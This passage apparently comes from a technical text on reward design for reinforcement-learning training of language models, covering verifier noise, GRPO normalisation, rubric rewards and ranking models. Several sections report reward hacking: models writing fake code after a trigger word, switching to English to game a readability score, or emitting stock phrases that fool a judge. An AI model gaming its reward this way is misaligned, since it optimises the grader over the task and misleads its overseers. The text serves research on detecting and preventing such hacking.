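With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, this is $0.1 + 0.7p$. The constant has no effect on the gradient, which keeps its direction but shrinks to 70% of its original size. If $a + b = 1$, right and wrong answers are equally likely to pass, so the training signal disappears. If $a + b > 1$, training favours wrong answers.

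*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) tested this prediction by flipping verdicts at random while training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

| False-positive rate $a$ | False-negative rate $b$ | $1-a-b$ | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
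| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of $1-a-b$ predicts the direction well. Rad and colleagues also argue that random noise slows learning without changing its final outcome, but they trained for only two passes through the data, so their runs can't confirm or refute this.

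False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same signal strength, as one would expect when the model usually fails. At a success rate of 12.8%, if a verifier passes 70% of wrong answers, only about 17% of the answers it passes are correct. If it instead fails 70% of correct answers, it passes few answers, but all of them are correct.

GRPO's normalisation gives isolated false positives an especially large effect. If the model can't solve a prompt at all, a perfect verifier would give all eight sampled answers a reward of zero, and there would be no update. If the verifier instead passes 5% of wrong answers, about a third of groups contain at least one false pass, and a lone false pass gets an advantage of +2.65. Random errors like these average out over many groups, but they make the updates noisier.

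The effect of reward errors also depends on how they are grouped. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. When they inverted the results of whole groups of responses at random, average performance late in training stayed within one point of the clean score at rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but dropped sharply at 40%. Inverting the results of 10% of individual responses lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, a larger drop than from inverting 20% of whole groups. This is partly because a group whose responses all have the same result still has matching results after the whole group is inverted, which does no harm, whereas inverting just one of them creates a false difference between responses.

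Tolerance of reward noise also varies by model. In a 2025 experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards on 30%.

Results from the Qwen maths models need particular caution. Another 2025 experiment in the same review gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model's training data included the test problems. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

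### Errors that depend on the response

A wrong reference answer violates the assumption behind the formula. Every correct answer to that problem fails, so $b = 1$ and $1-a-b = -a$. Training favours that wrong answer as soon as the model starts producing it.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested the effect of wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes. Earlier work had reported that training on such answers did little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in its dataset were right. After they removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean data, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other competition problems. Training on the wrong answers did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box.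 They also hand-checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 62%. Training on the corrected versions raised accuracy by 5 to 12%.

A wrong reference answer affects one problem at a time. A verifier with a general weakness is more dangerous, because the model can learn one trick that works everywhere. Suppose any response containing a certain phrase passes, the model uses the phrase with probability $t$, and it solves the problem with probability $p$ either way. The expected reward is then

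$$t + (1-t)\,p$$

Using the phrase more often raises the expected reward as long as $p$ is below 1. The gain in expected reward from getting better at the task is proportional to $1-t$, so it shrinks towards zero as the model uses the phrase more often. The false-positive rate, which the earlier formula treated as a constant, climbs towards 1 during training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses like this in an otherwise perfect verifier for sums of decimal numbers. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt after training. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

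| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of wrong answers pass, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Half of correct answers fail, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers fail if they use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Answers within 10% of the true value pass | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Anything containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Anything containing "python" passes | 0.6% | 2.0% |

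The two trigger words have such different results because the models write different things after them. A model that opens with "Certainly" then does the sum more or less properly, so its accuracy levels off. With "python", the models learned to write something that looked like code and then invent its output. Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger's effect depends mainly on how often the model uses it at the start and on whether the responses containing it are better or worse than average.

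A verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how much it harms training. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true value lets through fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. False negatives did much less harm. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating words, and both then improved at arithmetic.

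Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to repair most of the damage from the errors that caused a plateau, though "python" needed it on every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

These errors were planted in a toy task, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with ordinary verifiers. In one case, the judge was a language model that could be fooled by stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. A known weakness in a verifier doesn't always cause such failures. Incomplete unit tests on simple Python problems inflated the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on other problems did not change, and the share of false passes did not grow over 800 steps.

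Ordinary verifiers also tend to make different errors depending on their type. Rule-based maths checkers almost never pass a wrong answer, but on average they fail 7 to 14% of correct ones, mostly because of formatting and notation. Unit tests tend to pass incorrect code instead. Adding about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%. On MATH-500, one language-model judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones, so $1-a-b$ was about 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a rule-based checker on the same benchmark.

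Because the two kinds of error behave so differently, I would choose a strict verifier over a lenient one with the same $1-a-b$, at least where the model already succeeds sometimes. A common compromise is to run the rules first and have a small model recheck only the rejected answers. One such system gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and took 6% more time per step, though nobody has reported how many wrong answers the recheck accepts.

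### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Binary labels also come from people, for instance when chatbot users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This data usually has one response per prompt, whereas GRPO needs several graded responses to the same prompt and DPO needs a preferred and a rejected one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) for such data in 2024. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

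KTO first measures how much more likely the response has become since training began:

$$h(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reference point $z$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current model and the reference model, which is the average of $h$ over the responses that the current model would write. The loss for one labelled response is

$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda_{+}\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(h - z))\big] & \text{thumbs up} \\ \lambda_{-}\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - h))\big] & \text{thumbs down} \end{cases}$$

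where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the loss by raising $h$ above $z$ for liked responses and pushing it below $z$ for disliked ones. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the weights $\lambda_{+}$ and $\lambda_{-}$ can compensate for unequal numbers of labels. With three times as many thumbs-up as thumbs-down, for example, setting $\lambda_{-}$ to three times $\lambda_{+}$ gives each side equal total weight.

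KTO estimates $z$ with little computation by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the batch, and it treats the estimate as a constant when computing the gradient. The estimate plays a role similar to GRPO's group mean, but it doesn't depend on the other labels, so a batch with only thumbs-down labels still produces an update.

The gradient is largest when $h$ is close to $z$ and shrinks as $h$ moves away in either direction. A disliked response that the model has already made much less likely therefore has little effect on training, and so does a liked response whose $h$ is far below $z$. This is useful when the liked response was labeled by a misclick, but it also means that KTO learns little from good responses that are hard to learn.

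Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat preference-based methods on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. But in a later comparison from 2024, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found that DPO did better on paired data. Meng, Xia and Chen's 2024 paper on SimPO, a competing method, likewise reported that KTO scored below DPO in all four model set-ups on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an automated judge. Both comparisons split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples for KTO, which discards which response beat which. They are good evidence for using DPO when pairs exist, but they don't test KTO on the unpaired clicks it was designed for.

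## Scalar rewards

A graded score can separate two answers that both pass, and it can give a near miss more credit than nonsense. But training uses the size of the score directly, so errors in size matter as well as errors in the ranking of answers.

### Where graded scores come from

The oldest source of scalar rewards is a reward model, which developers usually train on human comparisons and sometimes on ratings. A general language model can also act as a judge and give a score from 1 to 10, often after writing a critique. A judge trained for this job is called a generative reward model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains one by having several frontier models grade the same answers and rewarding the judge for matching their median grade on each point.

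Programs also produce graded scores. In one experiment, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used the share of unit tests passed as the score. In another, it scored calls to external tools from −3 to 3 by how well the tool's name, the parameter names and the parameter values matched the reference.

Rubrics turn several yes/no judgements into one score, which makes them a popular choice for questions with no single right answer. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, each with a weight $w_k$, and a judge decides whether the response meets each one ($s_k = 1$) or not ($s_k = 0$). The reward, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines it, is

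$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for the dose and 2 for a warning about alcohol. An answer with the drug and the warning but no dose earns 7 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.7. The judge doesn't have to decide what a 7 means, but the rubric's writer had to decide that the dose is worth 1.5 times as much as the warning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this scoring that also awards points for avoiding undesirable properties, so an empty response still earns points for the mistakes it avoids.

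### How PPO and GRPO use the number

PPO compares each score with the prediction of its second network. If that network predicts a score of 5 for the prompt in the running example, the four answers get advantages of about +4, +2, −2 and −3, ignoring the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The unit of the score matters here. Doubling every score has the same effect on the balance as halving the penalty:

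$$\mathbb{E}[2r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

So a developer who switches to a reward model with a wider spread of scores also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, perhaps without noticing.

GRPO's normalisation cancels the unit. In the running example, it gives these advantages:

| Answer | Score | Advantage from the score | Advantage from pass/fail |
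|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +1.31 | +1 |
| B | 7 | +0.61 | +1 |
| C | 3 | −0.79 | −1 |
| D | 2 | −1.14 | −1 |

The squared advantages sum to four in both columns, and they sum to the group size whenever the rewards are not all equal. Grading therefore redistributes the update among the answers without making it larger. A's advantage is now more than twice B's. The gap between A and B is 0.70, half the 1.40 gap between B and C, which separates the right answers from the wrong ones. This is useful if A really is the better answer, but if the grader scored A higher only because it is longer, the model learns to write long answers.

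Scores also rarely tie, so almost every group has a gradient. A group of four wrong answers with different scores produces an update as large as any other group's, which can be a problem.

### Rewarding the least bad answer

Suppose all four answers are wrong and score −1, −1, −1 and −0.2. The group mean is −0.8, so the last answer has an advantage of +0.6, and training makes it more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.35 raises its advantage to +1.73, exactly what the only correct answer in a group of four gets with a pass/fail reward. Whenever the scores differ, at least one answer gets a positive advantage, because the advantages sum to zero. With pass/fail rewards, GRPO never gives a failed answer a positive advantage, because a failure never scores above the group mean.

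In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that some failed responses received a positive advantage. They were training Qwen3-8B to rate two candidate answers, and the reward was 1 or 0.5 (depending on the margin) if it rated the correct answer higher and −1 or −2 otherwise. In one case the model rated the wrong answer higher and got −1, but the group mean was −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125. In a batch from early in training, 18% of responses were failures with a positive advantage.

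Their remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below the lowest reward that counts as correct:

$$b = \max\big(R_{\text{min correct}},\ \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)\big)$$

With a threshold of 0, the four wrong answers have advantages equal to their rewards (−1, −1, −1 and −0.2), so training makes all four less likely. Once the group mean rises above the threshold, the method uses the mean as before and compares the correct answers with one another. The table gives average accuracy over 16 samples.

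| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO does slightly worse on the subject it trained on and better on the other one by a negligible 0.2 points. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO overfits. Results on difficult coding problems support this interpretation. GRPO's chance of solving one at least once in 16 tries fell from 87.0% halfway through training to 81.7% at the end, while CoRPO's rose from 75.6% to 80.9%.

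We might expect a small effect because a constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. When nearly every group falls below the threshold, clipping therefore leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, and an answer pushed down by 0.2 still becomes more likely relative to answers pushed down by 1. Clipping does change the individual steps. Early in training, positive advantages contributed about 0.3 times as much to CoRPO's loss as negative ones did, whereas under GRPO the two contributed equally. Garg and colleagues think this makes the model slower to concentrate on a few solutions. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about the dynamics of training, which four pairs of numbers can't confirm or rule out.

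### Magnifying small differences

Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates meaningless differences. Scores of 7.01, 7.00, 7.00 and 7.00 produce the same advantages as scores of 9, 2, 2 and 2, namely +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. A reward model with a continuous output will almost always give four equally good answers slightly different scores.

With pass/fail rewards, the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the effect of dividing by it varies between groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional rewards have no such limit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for models that recommend films, books and music. Its data are requests on Reddit, where several people reply with different titles. A natural graded reward for a title is the share of those people who named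 it. Suppose one of 40 people named a certain film and only one of eight generated lists includes it. The rewards are 0.025 and seven zeros, and the list with the film gets an advantage of +2.65. It would get the same advantage if all 40 people had named the film.

Training diverged in one run with this averaged reward on Llama-3.2-3B, where the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But when list length was controlled, Qwen3.5-2B trained normally with the same reward and scored within 0.1 points of a version trained with a 0/1 reward, over three seeds. Li and colleagues describe the amplification as a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

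They still chose 0/1 rewards for their new method, giving a title full credit if anyone had named it. The new method reached the older method's 2,000-step score in 25 to 53% as many steps. Both methods used 0/1 rewards, so this result is not evidence that binary rewards work better than graded ones. The older method scored each list against the replies of one person drawn at random, and the draw accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages.

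Omitting the division, as Dr. GRPO does, removes the amplification, and so does dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch. Both changes have a drawback, since dividing within each group gave better results for both kinds of reward in Li and colleagues' tests on the 2-billion-parameter model. A more modest fix would be to round the scores to a precision that the grader can reproduce, which turns meaningless differences back into ties.

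### Adding rewards together

Developers often want several things at once, such as a correct answer in the right format and under a length limit, and the easiest way to combine the rewards is to add them up. Equal weights do not then mean equal influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in large groups, if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $k$ and the final advantage is

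$$\frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is that reward's standard deviation. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. In effect the model trains on the second reward alone.

Their experiment on translation from English to Japanese used one reward for accuracy and one for readability, and the readability score varied more. Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually avoided Japanese altogether, answering in simple English that scored 0.99 for readability. Averaged over the test set, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. An outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

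The remedy in both *MO-GRPO* and *GDPO* is to normalise each reward separately within the group and only then add:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

With equal weights and uncorrelated rewards, each of the $K$ rewards then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the total. The translation model trained this way kept its accuracy (0.66), became slightly more readable (0.69), and won 68.8% of comparisons. GDPO also rescales the totals over the whole batch so that the updates don't grow as developers add more rewards.

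Liu, Dong and colleagues give a second reason for normalising each reward separately. Take two answers and two pass/fail rewards. If the first answer fails both checks and the second answer passes one, GRPO gives them −1 and +1. If the second answer passes both, GRPO still gives −1 and +1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between the two cases. Separate normalisation gives −2 and +2 when the second answer passes both.

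In tool-calling tests averaged over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of outputs in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division lowered accuracy to 29.3%, and none of the outputs had the correct format.

Their maths experiments paired correctness with a limit of 4,000 tokens. The limit is much easier to learn, and models met it within about 100 steps while their accuracy dropped. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often it broke the limit. Paying the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better, as these results on AIME, a mathematics competition, show:

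| Method | Length reward | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Always | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | Always | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination beat the untrained model's accuracy. On easier benchmarks the methods were often within a point of each other.

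Separate normalisation has a drawback that neither team discusses at length. It gives a reward with a tiny spread as much influence as the others, which is appropriate when the spread is small only because of the units, but not when the remaining variation is noise. For example, if all answers are about equally fluent, random differences in their fluency scores would influence the model as much as differences in correctness.

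### Exploiting a learned score

All of these problems can arise even if every score is accurate. When the score is learned, the policy can also find outputs that the grader overrates. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early case in which a GPT model was trained against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored very highly, so the model learned to steer its text towards a wedding, whatever the prompt.

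The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose 2023 study *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still uses as its main example. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

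$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less than the one before.

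An imperfect score does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy score that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks every output correctly, so picking the highest-scoring sample does no harm, however many samples are drawn. The curve's shape depends on whether optimisation favours the outputs that the grader overrates, and quality can even fall from the start.

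In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, training seems to have raised the proxy reward while making the model less accurate. Over three early checkpoints, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 44% and then to 33%. The divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01, so this usual measure of distance would have given little warning. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legalese.

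The most detailed recent evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubric rewards. They used either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) for training, and a panel of three frontier models checked the results against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

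| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit the model earned was for things its answers did not contain. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, this model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training stopped. The judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. Both judges made these errors in almost the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

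Using a better judge does not correct for a bad rubric. Even with the strong judge, panels that used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but panels that judged overall quality without them preferred the original. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance got worse. Rubrics tend to list things an answer should include, so a model can score well by including everything. Mahmoud and colleagues present this last link as a correlation.

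A reward model that grades better doesn't guarantee better training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, generative reward models that reason before grading do better on validation tasks than those that answer directly, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

Several groups are working on ways to detect and prevent reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random part of the rubric at each step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less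 likely the same answers become without the rubric. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising, but in all four of their runs this gap tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

### Graded against pass/fail rewards

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, compared a learned score, a pass/fail check and a combination that they call HERO. The combination lets the check decide and uses the reward model only to rank answers with the same verdict. Let $u$ be an answer's position between the lowest-scoring answer with its verdict ($u = 0$) and the highest ($u = 1$). The reward is

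$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the answer fails} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the four answers in the running example get rewards of 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. These are close to the pass/fail advantages but slightly favor A over B and C over D.

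One study trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 maths problems at a time. A program can easily check the answers to some of these problems, while answers to the others can take many forms. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy was 48.2% on the easily checked test problems and 47.1% on the others.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model | Pass/fail | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
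| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

In the comparison with HERO, the plain pass/fail reward beat the plain reward model wherever the training set included problems that the checker could handle. It lost by a large margin only when the training answers were hard to check and the test answers easy, and there the pass/fail model ended up slightly worse than before training. A test of the graders helps explain this. On 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, the best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The reward model, at a low cut-off, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

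HERO's margins are fairly convincing on the easily checked problems, where each figure averages eight samples per question. The hard-to-check results rest on one sample per question and a language model as judge. HERO's largest gain, from 61.0% to 73.2%, is on one of the two hard-to-check test sets, which has only 250 problems.

Grading the failures helped more than grading the successes. Giving all passing answers the same reward and grading only the failing ones raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on easily checked problems and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the others. This seems to conflict with CoRPO, which is designed to stop training from rewarding the better failures. The most likely explanation is that Garg and colleagues knew which answer was correct, whereas Tao and colleagues used a checker that rejects many correct answers, so a rejected answer with a high score may well be right.

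HERO's bounds also have less effect under standard GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If all four answers fail, their rewards lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but the division scales them up to the usual size, so the reward model's scores alone determine what the model learns from that group. HERO also multiplies each prompt's rewards by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. The same division would cancel this weight, so it can only have an effect if training applies it to the advantages or omits the division. Tao and colleagues credit the weighting with a gain of 1.2 points on easily checked problems.

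Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, make a theoretical case for graded rewards. Suppose a prompt for an image breaks down into $K$ yes/no requirements, and the true quality of an output is the number it meets. The graded reward is the fraction met, and the binary reward is 1 only if the output meets all of them. Let $q_k$ be the probability that an output meets exactly $k$. For two random outputs of different quality, the chance that the binary reward puts them in the right order is

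$$\frac{2 q_K (1 - q_K)}{1 - \sum_{k=0}^{K} q_k^2}$$

The numerator is the probability that exactly one of the two is perfect, and the denominator is the probability that they differ. With three requirements and probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 for meeting none, one, two or all of them, the result is 0.32/0.70, or about 46%. The graded reward correctly orders every pair that differs.

It does so by definition, because the theorem assumes that the requirements capture everything that matters and that the grader judges each one correctly. In the other 54% of cases, the binary reward produces a tie rather than a mistake. Real graders make mistakes. If each judgement is independently wrong 20% of the time, an output that meets two of the three requirements scores higher than one that meets only one 56% of the time, ties with it 31% of the time, and scores lower 12% of the time. Scoring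 the better output lower pushes the model in the wrong direction, whereas a tie from an accurate pass/fail check has no effect.

In their experiments the graded reward won clearly, though these involved image generators, not language models. The scores are for GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions:

| Image model | Before training | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
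| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The two rewards came from differently trained judges. The graded judge broke each prompt into requirements and the binary one gave a single verdict, so some of the gap may come from more careful checking. A fairer test would compute both rewards from the same list of judgements, with the graded reward as the fraction of requirements met and the binary reward as whether all of them were met. Another experiment in the same paper suggests how much the judge's accuracy matters. On visual puzzles such as mazes, the reward stayed graded but the judge was also given the correct solution, and success on mazes rose from 67.8% to 85.3%.

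### How current models combine them

Developers of large open models now use both kinds of reward, often for different tasks. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the DeepSeek-V4 report describes rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. The 2026 GLM-5 report lists criteria for chat and role-play, including instruction following, creativity and consistency over long dialogues, and the 2025 reports on Kimi K2 and Qwen3 describe similar criteria. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also finds rubrics, generative judges and programmatic checks in recent reports, and its own method combines a rubric score, an overall score and a score from code. The survey warns that developers often document these practices only partly, so outsiders can rarely tell how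 much each reward contributes.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, reports a study that used pass/fail checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found that the mixture worked better than either alone. *V-Rubrics* (2026) applies both to the same answer. It blends a 0/1 reward for the final answer with a rubric score, and gives no credit for either if the judge confirms one of the errors listed in the rubric. As with HERO and the conditional length reward, one judgement can override another, so a good score on one criterion can't make up for a failure on a more important one.

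*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, uses a weighted sum of a rubric score and rewards for format, citations and use of search. The rubric has the largest weight because it is supposed to matter most. But the training algorithm is standard GRPO, so the rubric's actual influence also depends on how much its scores vary within each group.

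## Ordinal rewards

Ordinal rewards only require a judge to rank two or more responses. This avoids having to choose rubric weights or the spacing between scores, which affect what a model learns and are easy to get wrong. However, most training methods then fit scores to the rankings, so they still have to determine how far apart the scores should be.

### From comparisons to scores

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that one response beats another is $P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their scores and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. To train a reward model on comparisons, developers usually take a language model, add an output layer that returns a single number, and minimise

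$$L = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

where $s_w$ is the score of the preferred response and $s_l$ that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. The gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, so a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points pulls on it about seven times as hard as one that it ranks correctly by two points.

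Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect these probabilities, since it cancels in $s_1 - s_2$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that it also doesn't change the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The constant multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized to sum to one.

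*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a fixed true score, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model, which has a similar curve.

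Reward models also have far less data per score than the Bradley-Terry model's original uses, such as ranking sports teams. Sun and colleagues compare them with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to estimate its score partly from responses with similar features. They also prove that the estimated gaps between scores approach the true gaps as data grows, provided the true score varies smoothly with those features.

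### Full rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to a ranking of $K$ responses. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for responses A to D, the probability of the order A, B, C, D is $0.64 \times 0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and the probability of the reverse order is about 0.0008. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

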